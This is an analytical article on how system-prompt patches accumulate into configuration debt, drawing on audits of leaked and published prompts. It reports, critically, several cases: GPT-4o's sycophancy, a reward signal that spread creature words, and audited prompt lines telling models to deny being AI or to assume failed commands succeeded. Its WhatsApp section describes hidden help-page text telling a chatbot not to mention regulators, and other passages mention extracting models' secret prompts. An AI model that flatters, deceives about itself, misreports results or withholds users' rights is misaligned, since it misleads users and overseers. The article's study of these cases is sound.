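# Accumulated system-prompt patches and configuration debt in deployed AI products

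## System prompts, instruction layers and technical debt

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a deployed language model receives before the user's first message. It gives a general-purpose model a particular job. The same model can answer an airline's customers or edit a bank's code, and much of the difference comes from a few pages of ordinary prose. When a product has a fault, a company can retrain the model or rewrite the software around it, but adding a sentence to the prompt takes only a minute. An instruction added to correct a specific observed fault is a patch. After a year or two of patches, a prompt can resemble old software, with lines whose purpose nobody remembers and which people are afraid to delete.

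Programmers call this problem technical debt when it occurs in software, meaning the future maintenance work a team takes on by choosing a quick solution now. The term fits prompts in some respects but is misleading in others, and explaining where it fits requires some detail about how instructions reach a model.

### How a harness builds the prompt

A language model takes a single input, a sequence of tokens, which are integers that each stand for a word or part of a word. Rules go into the same sequence as everything else. The harness is the software that prepares this sequence, runs the model's tools and manages how much of the conversation stays in the input. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines the harness as all of an agent's code, configuration and execution logic apart from the model. Each source of instructions the harness uses is an instruction layer.

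OpenAI has published a fairly complete account of the process for Codex, its coding agent. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the harness on the programmer's computer sends a server three things: instructions, tool definitions and a list of messages. The server arranges them. A system message comes first, and the server controls its content. The tool definitions follow, then the instructions, which by default come from a file specific to the model in use. After that come the messages:

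- a description of the folders the agent may write to, and of when it must ask permission;
- any standing instructions from the programmer's own settings;
- project instructions from several files, with the more specific ones later;
- a note of the current folder;
- the request that the person typed.

Each message has a role label (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of weight). This ranking is called an instruction hierarchy, though models may not always follow it. The final step converts the text into numbers. OpenAI's Python package for this step has a function that takes a conversation of system, developer and user messages and returns a single list of tokens.

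Whenever the model calls a tool, the harness appends the result and resubmits the whole sequence, so the model receives the standing instructions at every step of a task. Codex also tends to add instructions rather than edit them. If permissions change during a conversation, the harness inserts a new permissions message and leaves the old one in place, because the server can reuse earlier computation only if the beginning of the prompt stays identical. This saves money but leaves two permissions messages in the prompt.

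Other harnesses follow the same general plan with different parts. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes project instruction files named CLAUDE.md. The harness collects these from the current folder and every folder above it and joins them end to end, rather than letting one replace another. It also loads the opening of a memory index, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, which the model wrote for itself in earlier sessions. Anthropic uses "system prompt" only for the block that comes before all this, and delivers CLAUDE.md after it as a user message. In the wider sense of the term, the standing text in both places counts. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) assembles its system prompt from six modules: identity, memory, tool guidance, runtime details, behavioural rules and skills. OpenDev, the agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*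 (2026), takes this modular approach furthest. It stores each section of the prompt as a separate file with a condition and a priority number. At start-up it checks the conditions and joins the sections that pass, so no single file on disk contains the prompt that the model receives.

In an invented example from outside programming, an online shop called Harrow Lamps runs a customer-support assistant on another company's model, and a customer writes to the assistant in December 2026.

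| Line | Text | Layer | Who wrote it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do not reveal one person's account details to another. | Vendor | Model company, January 2026 |
| 2 | issue_refund: returns money to the customer's card. Check the order number first. | Tool description | Payments engineer, February 2026 |
| 3 | You answer questions from customers of Harrow Lamps. Be brief. | Developer | Product manager, February 2026, at launch |
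| 4 | Do not apologise. | Developer (patch) | Support lead, April 2026, after a run of grovelling replies |
| 5 | IMPORTANT: always acknowledge the customer's frustration first. | Developer (patch) | Customer-retention team, June 2026, after complaints of curtness |
| 6 | Never refund more than $200. | Developer | Finance, July 2026 |
| 7 | Mention the summer sale on floor lamps. | Developer | Marketing, July 2026 |
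| 8 | Customers may return goods within 30 days of delivery. | Project file | Legal team, September 2025 |
| 9 | This customer prefers to be called Dr Osei. | Saved memory | The model, October 2026 |
| 10 | My lamp arrived cracked. Can I have my $240 back? | User | The customer, today |

The model receives the text column and some role labels, but not the last column. At most companies, the next employee who opens the file probably doesn't get that column either. The summer sale ended months ago. Lines 4 and 5 are both reasonable answers to a real complaint, but they conflict.

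### An instruction is not a lock

Line 6 is a guardrail rule, a written instruction that forbids or limits a behaviour. Asked for a $240 refund, the model will probably refuse, and it may refuse in every trial that Harrow runs. But the rule can't block the payment if the model tries to issue it. A refund tool that rejects any amount above $200 would block the payment whatever the model does.

Anthropic's documentation makes the same distinction, describing CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration". It says developers should write a hook if they need to block an action regardless of what the model decides. A hook is a small program that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as just before a tool call. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* notes that a hook's configuration is outside the model's main context.

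Someone reading only a system prompt can't always tell which of its rules software enforces. The Codex permissions message, for example, describes a sandbox, a restricted area in which commands run. Codex enforces that sandbox for its own shell tool, but it enforces no limits on tools supplied by outside servers, which must apply their own.

### What Cunningham meant by debt

Ward Cunningham coined the debt metaphor while working on WyCASH+, a program for managing portfolios of short-term securities. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, Cunningham (1992) wrote, "Shipping first time code is like going into debt." A little debt speeds development if the team repays it promptly with a rewrite. The interest is the time programmers lose to code that is not quite right, and an organisation that never repays can come to a standstill.

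In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, the transcript of a 2009 video, Cunningham approved of shipping early on a partial understanding, provided the code expressed that understanding as well as it could. The debt was the gap between the program and what the team had since learned, and repaying it meant rewriting the program as if they had known it all along. He said that a program that only gains features eventually contains no understanding at all. Many people later took the metaphor to mean doing sloppy work and promising to tidy it up, a reading Cunningham rejected.

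Cunningham's version of the metaphor fits prompt patches much better than the popular one, because nobody at Harrow Lamps did careless work. The company learned in April that its assistant grovelled and in June that it had become curt. A rewrite would have combined both lessons in one instruction about tone, but the prompt instead has two separate instructions that each reflect part of the lesson. Cunningham also said that repaying the debt is feasible only if the old code makes clear what its author was thinking. A later editor can learn very little about that from "Do not apologise".

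### Hidden debt in machine-learning systems

In 2015 Sculley, Holt and colleagues, all at Google, extended the metaphor of technical debt to machine learning in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They drew on engineering experience rather than experiments, and had in mind systems that predicted things like ad clicks from numerical inputs. Four of their ideas are relevant to prompts.

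The best known is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In a model with inputs x₁ to xₙ, if the distribution of x₁ changes, the importance or weights of the other n − 1 inputs may all change. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect. Lines in a prompt are entangled in a similar way, since the model processes them together and any line can alter the effect of another. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) provides a simple laboratory example. To test an agent without its predefined tools, the researchers also had to rewrite the base prompt, which directed the model to those tools, so their comparison varied both tools and instructions.

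Prompt changes are easier to undo than changes to the Google systems, where training could build the entanglement into learned weights. Editing a prompt changes no weights, so restoring the old text restores the old behaviour, as long as the model and the rest of the sequence have stayed the same. "Everything" is also a slogan, and how much one line affects the rest has to be measured. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) describes a wording change that fixes one behaviour and silently breaks three others, but gives no data for that ratio.

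Configuration debt is technical debt in settings and instructions rather than program code. In a 2015 paper, Sculley and colleagues observed that engineers treat configuration as an afterthought, even though a mature system can have far more lines of it than of ordinary code. They wanted configurations to be easy to write as a small change from the previous one, hard to get wrong by hand, easy to compare, and easy to check automatically. They also wanted unused settings to be detectable and every change to be reviewed. A team can compare and review prompts by keeping them in the same repository as its code, but unused prompt lines are harder to detect than unused settings. A tool can find out whether a program looks up a setting, whereas a model receives every line of a prompt on every call, so someone has to test whether a line affects the model's behaviour. The nearest technique in the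 paper is to leave out one input at a time and measure the result, which is called ablation when applied to prompts.

Syntax errors in prompt configuration can go unnoticed. In Claude Code, a developer can restrict a rule to certain files with a short header. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the header contains a syntax error, the harness ignores the header and loads the rule for all files. The parse error appears only in debug mode.

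Undeclared consumers are systems that use a model's output without the model owners' knowledge, so an improvement to the model can break them. Prompted products have these too. A reporting script at Harrow Lamps, for example, might count refunds by searching replies for a stock phrase. Instruction files can also have undeclared consumers. Many repositories contain an AGENTS.md file that developers wrote for other coding agents. Since version 2.1.277, Claude Code by default reads that file if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the current folder or above, so a software update can cause a new tool to use the file without its developers knowing. Sculley and colleagues recommended access restrictions to expose hidden consumers. A log of which instruction files load can help with this, but it doesn't show which behaviour depends on which phrase.

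Dead experimental code paths are branches that programmers added for a trial and never removed. The paper's example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Dead code does nothing until some condition triggers it. The equivalent in a prompt is a conditional section of the kind OpenDev uses, which can go untested for a year until its condition is met. Line 7 in the Harrow prompt is also obsolete, but it enters every call, uses tokens, and may well send a customer looking for a sale that closed in August.

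Prompts are even further than data from anything a compiler can check, and this difference underlies all four comparisons. The 2015 paper only partly anticipates it, noting that compilers and linkers can trace dependencies in code but that few comparable tools exist for data. A programming language defines what a statement does, and a compiler rejects a malformed one. A line in a prompt only makes some outputs more likely and others less likely, by an amount that depends on the model. Dingler describes a small laboratory run in which an automatic optimiser rewrote an instruction for sorting support tickets. The winning version classified seven of eight test tickets correctly, against six for the original, but a difference of one ticket is no evidence of improvement. The process accepted this version even though it contained the optimiser's own stray deliberation and broke off in the middle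 of a guideline, whereas a compiler would have rejected a program in that state.

A prompt can start failing even if nobody edits it, because its effect depends on the model. Dingler cites measurements by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who gave the same task to two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart in 2023. The March version got 84% right and the June version 51%. Those models have long been retired, but OpenAI still ships Codex with separate instructions for particular models, which suggests that the problem remains.

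### Prompt debt, and why it is not the same as length

Dingler uses "prompt debt" for the liability that builds up when people develop prompts by trying a wording, reading an output and trying again. It includes prompts without owners, tests or documentation, and phrases whose purpose no one remembers ("do not apologize" is one of his examples). It also includes unstated dependence on a particular model version, and test baselines that exist only in the memory of someone who has left. Prompt debt is configuration debt held in prompts. It is unusually hard to notice because prompts, in Dingler's words, "look self-documenting while being anything but". For example, anyone can read line 5 of the Harrow prompt without learning whether it is still needed.

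Developers admit to some of this debt in code comments, which researchers can count. Dingler argues that most of it is silent, since a team with no specification and no tests cannot see it. That is plausible, but nobody has measured silent debt because it is hidden. He also gives an economic reason why it stays silent. Ordinary software tests cost almost nothing to run, whereas teams pay for every model call in a prompt test. Testing a three-call chain on 114 example tickets, with five samples per ticket, takes 1,710 calls after every prompt change, however small.

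There is also no agreed unit for the debt. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 sources on AI-assisted programming, lists prompt debt among the emerging categories and reports that no standard benchmark or metric specific to language models yet exists. Lines are easy to count, but *PromptDebt* (Aljohani and Do, 2025), a study of developers' code comments, treats length as only one of the issues that make up prompt debt. It also notes that longer prompts cost more to run. Anthropic advises keeping each CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines, saying that longer files take up context and reduce adherence.

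Those are good reasons to keep a prompt short, but they concern what it costs to run today, while debt concerns how hard it will be to change. Dingler's appendix illustrates the difference with a ticket-summarising prompt of a few short sentences. He presents it first as a message typed into a chat window, then as a managed file with an owner, a version number, a named model, a set of 114 test tickets and pass marks for each release. The wording could be identical in both. A prompt of several thousand words could be managed this way throughout, and be expensive to run without being in debt. Harrow's five developer lines are unmanaged, like the chat message.

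Claude Code strips block comments from CLAUDE.md before the text reaches the model, so maintainers can use them to record who added each patch, when, and which fault it was meant to fix, without adding tokens to the model's context.

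## What deployed system prompts contain and how they have grown

The Harrow Lamps prompt fits in a ten-line table, but the prompts in commercial AI products often run to thousands of words. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) analysed 407 of them from 62 vendors. They took the texts in June and July 2026 from four public, volunteer-run collections of leaked, reconstructed and officially published prompts. Grouping near-identical copies left 370 distinct prompts. The study covers vendors' product prompts, including those built into coding agents, but not project instruction files such as CLAUDE.md.

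The 155 chat-assistant prompts averaged 5,630 words, and the 108 coding-agent prompts averaged 3,878. Another 99 prompts, for narrow functions such as a voice mode, averaged 1,368. In every group except the smallest, the standard deviation was larger than the mean, so the averages don't indicate a typical length.

### Mostly instructions about tools

Patsakis and colleagues split each prompt into paragraph-like blocks and used a program to sort the blocks by their vocabulary. Instructions about tools and protocols made up 58.0% of the words, followed by formatting and style (12.4%), memory and context (7.4%), safety policy (5.4%), the assistant's identity (2.9%) and legal matters (2.1%). Explicit warnings about hostile instructions hidden in outside text made up 0.2%. The remaining 11.7% fit none of these categories.

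The sorting was crude, and a paragraph with two purposes counted wholly towards the stronger one. In a pilot check on 48 blocks, six from each category, the program was right on 35, or 73%. It was right on four of the six tool-text blocks and four of the six safety-policy blocks. The check was itself automatic, with no human coder. Still, the errors would have to be very lopsided to overturn the main result. Even if a third of the tool text were really safety policy, tool text would lead by about 39% to 25%.

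A readability program that used none of the same rules supports the same conclusion. Difficult words made up about 30% of the shortest prompts but only 15% of the longest, which suggests that prompts get longer mainly through plain, repetitive text about tools.

The researchers also counted lines with emphatic markers such as CRITICAL, NEVER or MUST NOT. Of 4,725 such lines, 639 concerned tools, 478 the safety of files and code, 468 formatting, and only 56 harmful content. Nearly half of the lines, and possibly more, fell into none of the nine reported categories, so this ranking is less reliable than the word shares. The low count for harmful content also doesn't show that vendors care little about harm, because one sentence can set a policy and much of a model's caution comes from training rather than the prompt.

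The large share of tool text matters for maintenance because tools change whenever engineers change the product. Some of this text also moves between companies. RooCode is a coding agent that began as an open-source copy of another agent, Cline, and 54% of the five-word sequences in its prompt also occur in Cline's. The figure for Tencent's CodeBuddy is 50%, and its sentence introducing the assistant matches Cline's except for the name. A team that starts from another product's prompt also inherits its patches, probably without the complaints or bug reports that led to them.

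### Published prompts and their longer leaked versions

Anthropic publishes an archive of prompts for its Claude chat apps, so Patsakis and colleagues could compare five of them with leaked prompts for the same models.

| Claude model | Words in published prompt | Words in leaked prompt | Share of published text found in the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
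| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Mean | 3,080 | 20,215 | 76% |

The last column counts five-word sequences that match word for word. For every model except Sonnet 4.6, most of the published prompt reappears in the leaked one, along with many thousands of words about tools. On average, safety policy makes up 34.5% of the published texts and 8.9% of the leaked ones, while material about tools makes up 17.1% and 57.2%.

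Reading only the official versions gives a misleading idea of what the model receives. But the leaked prompts contain more text about safety, with roughly 1,800 words of safety policy compared with 1,060 in a published prompt, based on multiplying the average shares by the average lengths.

Anthropic's *System prompts*, as of June 2026, partly explains the gap. For current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. A copy taken from a chat with search, memory and file tools turned on would be much longer. The comparison covers only Anthropic because no other vendor in the four collections had a comparable dated archive.

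### How much changes from one release to the next

The same archive records dated revisions. Patsakis and colleagues measured turnover, which is words added plus words removed, so a replaced word counts twice. Over 12 published releases of the Claude Sonnet prompt, turnover averaged 1,319 words from one release to the next, and net change averaged 362. Over nine releases of the Opus prompt, the averages were 1,424 and 585.

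The net figures probably don't distinguish growth from shrinkage, because eight successive gains of 585 words would total 4,680, more than the whole published Opus 4.8 prompt. Either way, the figures imply that an average release removed at least 400 words. Anthropic evidently cuts and rewrites its published core as well as adding to it, which is some evidence against the idea that every prompt only accumulates text.

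Leaked versions seem far less stable. One chain of leaked Claude prompts averaged a turnover of 15,049 words per step. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the leaked prompt gained 16,946 words and lost 9,959, while the published prompt grew by only 859. Leaked ChatGPT prompts turned over 9,632 words per step and leaked Grok prompts 1,940. Patsakis and colleagues treat these numbers as evidence about the leak record, not about what the companies changed. If a volunteer captures the tool definitions in one release but misses them in the next, thousands of words seem to have been removed.

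That problem also affects the best-known figures for growth across the industry. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, audited the prompts of 88 commercial products from six public collections. Average length rose from about 9,000 characters for products from 2024 to over 30,000 by the end of 2025. Each period's average covers different products, so part of the rise could come from a change in the mix of products or from more complete leaks. For example, their copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt has 102,000 characters, while another collection's copy, which includes the full tool definitions, has 237,000. A threefold rise is large enough that some of it is probably real, but the exact multiple is unreliable.

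### What the AISPA audit counted

Lin and colleagues wanted to know whether prompts serve the people who use the products. Their unit was the span, usually a single sentence, which they judged on eight dimensions:

- openness about being an AI;
- truthfulness;
- privacy;
- safe use of tools;
- respect for the user's choices;
- handling of unsafe requests;
- prevention of harm;
- fairness.

They left out instructions that a product needs to function. "Use the add_memory tool to store user preferences" would not count, but a clause that forbids storing sensitive information would.

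The audit had three rounds. First, the model Claude Opus 4.6 read each prompt once for every dimension and proposed spans, instructed to include doubtful cases. Six trained annotators then rejected weak proposals and added spans the model had missed. In earlier practice on 20 shared spans, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on average. Finally, three experts settled the labels together. A span kept the label "problematic" only if all three agreed, because a false accusation could damage a company's reputation.

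In this scheme, a problematic instruction encourages deception, unsafe behaviour, invasion of privacy, manipulation, bias or harmful content. One prompt instructed the model never to admit to being an AI language model. Another told a coding agent to assume that a command had worked if the expected output did not appear. More products were at fault on respect for the user's choices (18.2%) than on any other dimension, largely because agents' prompts told them to carry out planned actions without asking first.

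The final dataset has 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones, spread over 1,818 spans. The abstract gives a total of 3,249 instructions, which doesn't match these counts. Of the 88 products, 87 had at least one protective instruction, 21 covered all eight dimensions, and 34 had at least one problematic instruction. The experts set aside another 29 spans as borderline, such as an instruction never to suggest ending the conversation.

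The average number of protective instructions per product rose from 15.0 in 2024 to 38.4 at the end of 2025. The prompts grew even faster in length, so the number of protective instructions per thousand characters fell from about 1.7 to under 1.3. The share of products with a problematic instruction declined unevenly, from 67% in the first quarter of 2025 to 19% in the third and 29% in the fourth, though these figures come from small groups of products.

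Lin and colleagues classified instructions by their effect on users, so these findings do not show how many were patches. An instruction to tell the truth might have been in the first draft or added last week after a complaint, and the growth in protective text is compatible with either.

### Details that can expire and rules that may clash

Patsakis and colleagues came closer to measuring configuration debt when they counted the web addresses, dates, version numbers, model names and software packages written directly into prompts. Each of these details can become wrong even if nobody edits the prompt. The highest count, 922, was in a 34,900-word prompt for Anthropic's Cowork agent, but 753 of those were mentions of just 15 model names. The program that counted these details didn't check whether any were out of date.

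It also looked for pairs of instructions that could conflict. Of the 407 files, 286 called for both concision and thoroughness, 116 both banned lists and required lists, tables or similar formatting, and 85 included instructions both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them. These counts are upper limits on a few kinds of conflict, because a prompt can reasonably call for short answers to greetings and long ones to research questions. Finding the real contradictions requires reading each prompt more closely.

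### Three ways outsiders see a prompt

Most of the prompts in these studies were extracted, meaning that someone got a deployed model to output its own instructions. Of the 407 files that Patsakis and colleagues used, only 31 were official publications. Vendors often tell models to keep their prompts secret, but the size of the collections shows that this works poorly.

The model generates the text of an extracted prompt and can omit, reword or invent passages. The collections' maintainers told Lin and colleagues that they repeat an extraction in separate sessions and check that the results agree. Lin and colleagues also compared copies across collections. They found a second copy for 50 of the 88 products, and in 22 cases the best match overlapped by more than 70%, including eight that were almost identical. Low overlap doesn't prove that a copy is inaccurate, because collectors capture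 different amounts and vendors change their prompts between captures.

A model asked for its system prompt can also output the wrong one. In July 2025, users tried to get Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of xAI's Grok chatbot, to reveal its prompt. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the model might have searched the web and returned the published prompt for ordinary Grok 4. He couldn't tell from outside whether it had.

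Open-source code is a better source because it contains the text that the harness will send. For example, Mistral, a French AI company, keeps the prompts for its Vibe coding agent in readable files. OpenAI's Codex instructions for GPT-5.5 contained a rule beginning "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", which Willison quoted in April 2026. The rule looks very much like a patch, though a reader can't tell from the line what fault it was meant to fix.

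But, as with Codex, a server can add text that the published code doesn't contain. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, without supplying it, and got the correct answer. He concluded that OpenAI was adding hidden text. Another user extracted what seemed to be that text, including a default setting for answer length. Willison thought it was probably accurate but couldn't confirm it. So developers who write every word of their own prompt may not know everything the model receives.

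The third route, publication by the vendor, avoids invented text, but the company decides what to include and when to update it. Anthropic's archive begins in July 2024 and covers its web and mobile apps, but not the programming interface that other companies build on. In March 2026 Anthropic said that it updated the prompt periodically and that some models had several dated entries. The copy that Patsakis and colleagues used ran to May 28, 2026. Outsiders can see reversals because Anthropic keeps old versions. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reports that within months Anthropic's instructions went from allowing some sexual or violent themes in creative writing to forbidding graphic sexual or violent content.

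xAI has published Grok prompts in a public code repository, with each edit visible. Neumann and colleagues traced several changes there in one week of July 2025, including the removal of a line about politically incorrect claims and the addition of a similar one three days later. The record was incomplete at the moment it mattered most. After Grok produced antisemitic posts that month, Willison guessed that two published lines were responsible. Two days later he had to correct himself, because xAI blamed wording that had never appeared in the repository. The company was copying prompts there by hand, and Willison urged it to automate the process. In April 2026 he called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its consumer chat products, a description that leaves xAI out.

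### Instructions in WhatsApp's help pages

Even a complete and current system prompt may not contain every instruction that reaches the model. On October 8, 2026, Redact, which sells software for deleting personal data, noticed hidden text in the code of WhatsApp's help pages. Browsers never displayed the text, which was addressed to an AI. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) reported that Redact then read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 hidden blocks of text on 80 of them.

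Most of the hidden text was routine, such as notes on words that customers confuse. One passage protected users by telling the chatbot never to suggest entering a false age. Two others were more troubling. WhatsApp lets people delete an account only from the app on their main phone, so someone who has lost the phone has to wait for automatic deletion. The hidden text for that situation, on the account-deletion page, included the order "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." The second passage, on the page about reporting and blocking, barred the chatbot from citing privacy laws once a user mentioned lawyers or courts, even if the user had brought up those laws.

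The first order conflicts with WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) points out that the policy, effective from July 2026, informs users of their right to complain to the Irish regulator or another competent authority. WhatsApp told WIRED that the instructions were for its support chatbot, that a bug had exposed them, and that it wanted the chatbot to avoid giving legal advice. This reasonably explains much of the second block but explains the first less well, since mentioning a regulator is hardly legal advice when the company does so in its own policy.

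Redact read the instructions but not the chatbot's answers, so nobody outside the company knows whether the model followed them. When Redact checked again on October 18, all 102 blocks were gone. Internet Archive copies still show the text on the deletion page as it was on October 9.

The case also illustrates an ordinary maintenance problem. The hidden block on the deletion page repeated the waiting periods from the visible note above it: 30 days for a deactivated account and 120 days for an inactive one (365 in the United States). If an employee had updated only the visible note, the chatbot would still have had the old figures.

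### Disclosure rules and what users want

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires language models bought by US federal agencies to avoid built-in partisan judgments unless users can readily see them. The order directs the government's budget office to let vendors meet this transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. A vendor could therefore comply without disclosing its prompt, and the order gives the public no right to read what agencies receive.

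Of the 109 people Neumann and colleagues asked, 89% wanted at least some transparency about system prompts. Only 27% wanted the full text, and 23% preferred a summary. When asked about timing, 60% chose their first use of a product and 55% chose system updates. Most (73%) also accepted that open publication could create security risks.

These are stated preferences from a small group that knew more than most. Only 12% had been wholly unaware of system prompts, and 44% used AI at least daily. Participants also received an explanation of system prompts, with examples, before giving their opinions. They gave up nothing by favouring openness, so their more detailed answers are more informative. While 79% wanted some influence over the instructions, only 8% wanted to edit them freely, and more preferred set preferences or a choice of ready-made options.

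## Why fixes are added easily and removed rarely

A person who adds a patch knows which fault it is meant to fix, but someone who wants to delete it a year later usually doesn't, and still has to work out what might go wrong. The goblin rule in OpenAI's Codex instructions is a rare patch whose history is public from fault to fix.

### Where the goblin rule came from

Journalists found the rule against mentioning goblins before OpenAI explained it. In Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins*, the reporter wondered whether the creatures it listed were canary words, planted to reveal attacks on the prompt, but thought a random list would work better. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) later traced the fault to training for an optional ChatGPT personality called "Nerdy".

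The Nerdy system prompt called for playful language, and OpenAI encouraged that style during reinforcement learning with a reward signal (an automatic score for each answer). The signal turned out to give higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than answers to the same problems without those words.

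OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but over training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers produced without the prompt. OpenAI thinks that some of the model's own answers then became examples for later training, which strengthened the habit. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%, which did not seem alarming at first. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The company retired the personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

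By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added the rule to the instructions. Correcting the model would have required more training and another round of checks, while the new line took effect as soon as Codex loaded it. The rule names only creatures that OpenAI's investigation had identified as verbal tics. It leaves out frogs because most of the model's mentions of frogs were legitimate.

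The prompt contained the rule twice, word for word. Gizmodo quoted both copies, one just after a line about matching the tone to the personality and the other just after a warning against platitudes. OpenAI's account doesn't explain the repetition. Someone may have wanted extra emphasis, or two people may have fixed the same complaint. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the rule, for users who liked the goblins. The command deletes every line containing "goblins", so it removes both copies. A person editing the file by hand could easily miss one.

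### Temporary fixes at xAI and OpenAI

In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 often searched for Elon Musk's opinions when they asked for its own. xAI edited the prompt in response. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the new text included a note that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". This is unusually good practice, since a later editor can learn from the note why the instruction exists and when it might become unnecessary. Two days later, xAI had added a line beginning "Responses must stem from your independent analysis". The line, as The Decoder quoted it, doesn't indicate that it is temporary. In a statement that Willison quoted, xAI said only that it had "tweaked the prompts" and would make further adjustments as needed.

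OpenAI had used the same kind of stopgap three months earlier, after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI blamed several training changes that had looked good separately, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

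Some outsiders suspected the prompt instead. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had compared what he said were GPT-4o's system prompts from before and after the rollback, and had identified wording that could have caused the flattery. The comparison can't establish whether it did, because OpenAI had edited the prompt as a remedy, and the two versions might well differ even if the old wording had done no harm.

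The GPT-4o case was relatively easy to repair because a better-behaved model already existed, but the prompt change still came first. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also listed refining training and system prompts among further steps against flattery, so prompt wording was part of the longer-term plan.

All three patches were reasonable responses to an urgent fault. The difficulty comes later, when someone has to decide whether the wording still does anything.

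### Two rules that each look useless

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why that decision is hard. It treats a prompt as a list of instructions that a maintainer adjusts without seeing the full set of requirements. The maintainer sees only some of the failures, and a failure doesn't reveal which instruction caused it or should have prevented it. Models also sometimes break rules already in the prompt, and a maintainer who sees such a failure may add a second version of the rule.

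Suppose that Harrow Lamps, the invented shop from earlier, has these two lines in its assistant's prompt:

- Never promise a delivery date.
- Do not tell customers when an order will arrive.

A careful employee removes the first line and runs some test conversations. The assistant still avoids giving dates because the second line is there. The employee puts the first line back, removes the second and gets the same result. Both lines now look useless, but if the employee deletes both, the assistant starts promising dates again. The two copies of the goblin rule would probably also look useless if they were tested one at a time.

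To rule out every trap of this kind, a maintainer would have to test combinations of lines as well as single lines. Each line can be kept or removed, so a prompt with n lines has 2ⁿ possible versions. Ten lines give 1,024 versions, and thirty-nine lines, the median length of the instruction files in Chakrabarti's data, give about 550 billion.

This worst case overstates the difficulty of ordinary tidying. The employee could delete the first line permanently, then test removing the second from the prompt that remains. That test would fail, so the second line would stay. One such pass takes n rounds of testing and avoids the trap with the duplicates, though it doesn't guarantee the shortest possible prompt. Chakrabarti also used single-line removals to find a smaller version of the reference prompts in the experiment described below. A lack of tests is probably a more common obstacle. The one-pass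 method works only if the tests cover everything the lines protect and the team repeats them often enough to allow for the model's inconsistency.

A recorded reason makes the job much easier. If each delivery rule had a note beside it reading "added after complaints about missed dates", the employee would know at once that the two lines were related and what to test. The note won't cover side effects that the line's author never intended, so it slightly overstates the benefit to say, in Chakrabarti's notation, that the work falls from O(2ⁿ) to O(1), which would mean it no longer depends on the length of the prompt.

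### How forgotten reasons make a file grow

The next step is to work out what happens to a file as people forget its reasons. The model measures an instruction's age in commits, which are saved changes to the file. Deletion hazard, h(a), is the chance that a maintainer deletes an instruction at age a, given that it has survived until then. Chakrabarti assumes that a maintainer deletes an instruction only if two conditions hold:

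h(a) ≈ ρ(a) × s(a)

Here ρ(a) is the probability that someone can still recover the reason for the instruction, and s(a) is the probability that the instruction is unnecessary. In the model, the same fraction of the remaining reasons is lost at every commit, so ρ(a) = e^(−ba), where b is the rate of forgetting.

The chance of surviving to age a, written S(a), is the product of the chances of surviving each commit so far:

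S(a) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(a))

This product shrinks towards zero only if the hazards add up to infinity. Under geometric forgetting, their sum is finite, at most 1/(1 − e^(−b)), because s(a) can't exceed 1. S(a) therefore levels off at a value above zero, S∞, which is the share of instructions that nobody ever deletes. An instruction that survives its first few commits is fairly safe, because hardly anyone remembers enough to remove it.

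If maintainers add A instructions per commit and a fraction S∞ of them is never removed, the expected length after t commits is approximately A × S∞ × t, plus a constant. The file therefore grows linearly, even if the work it describes never changes.

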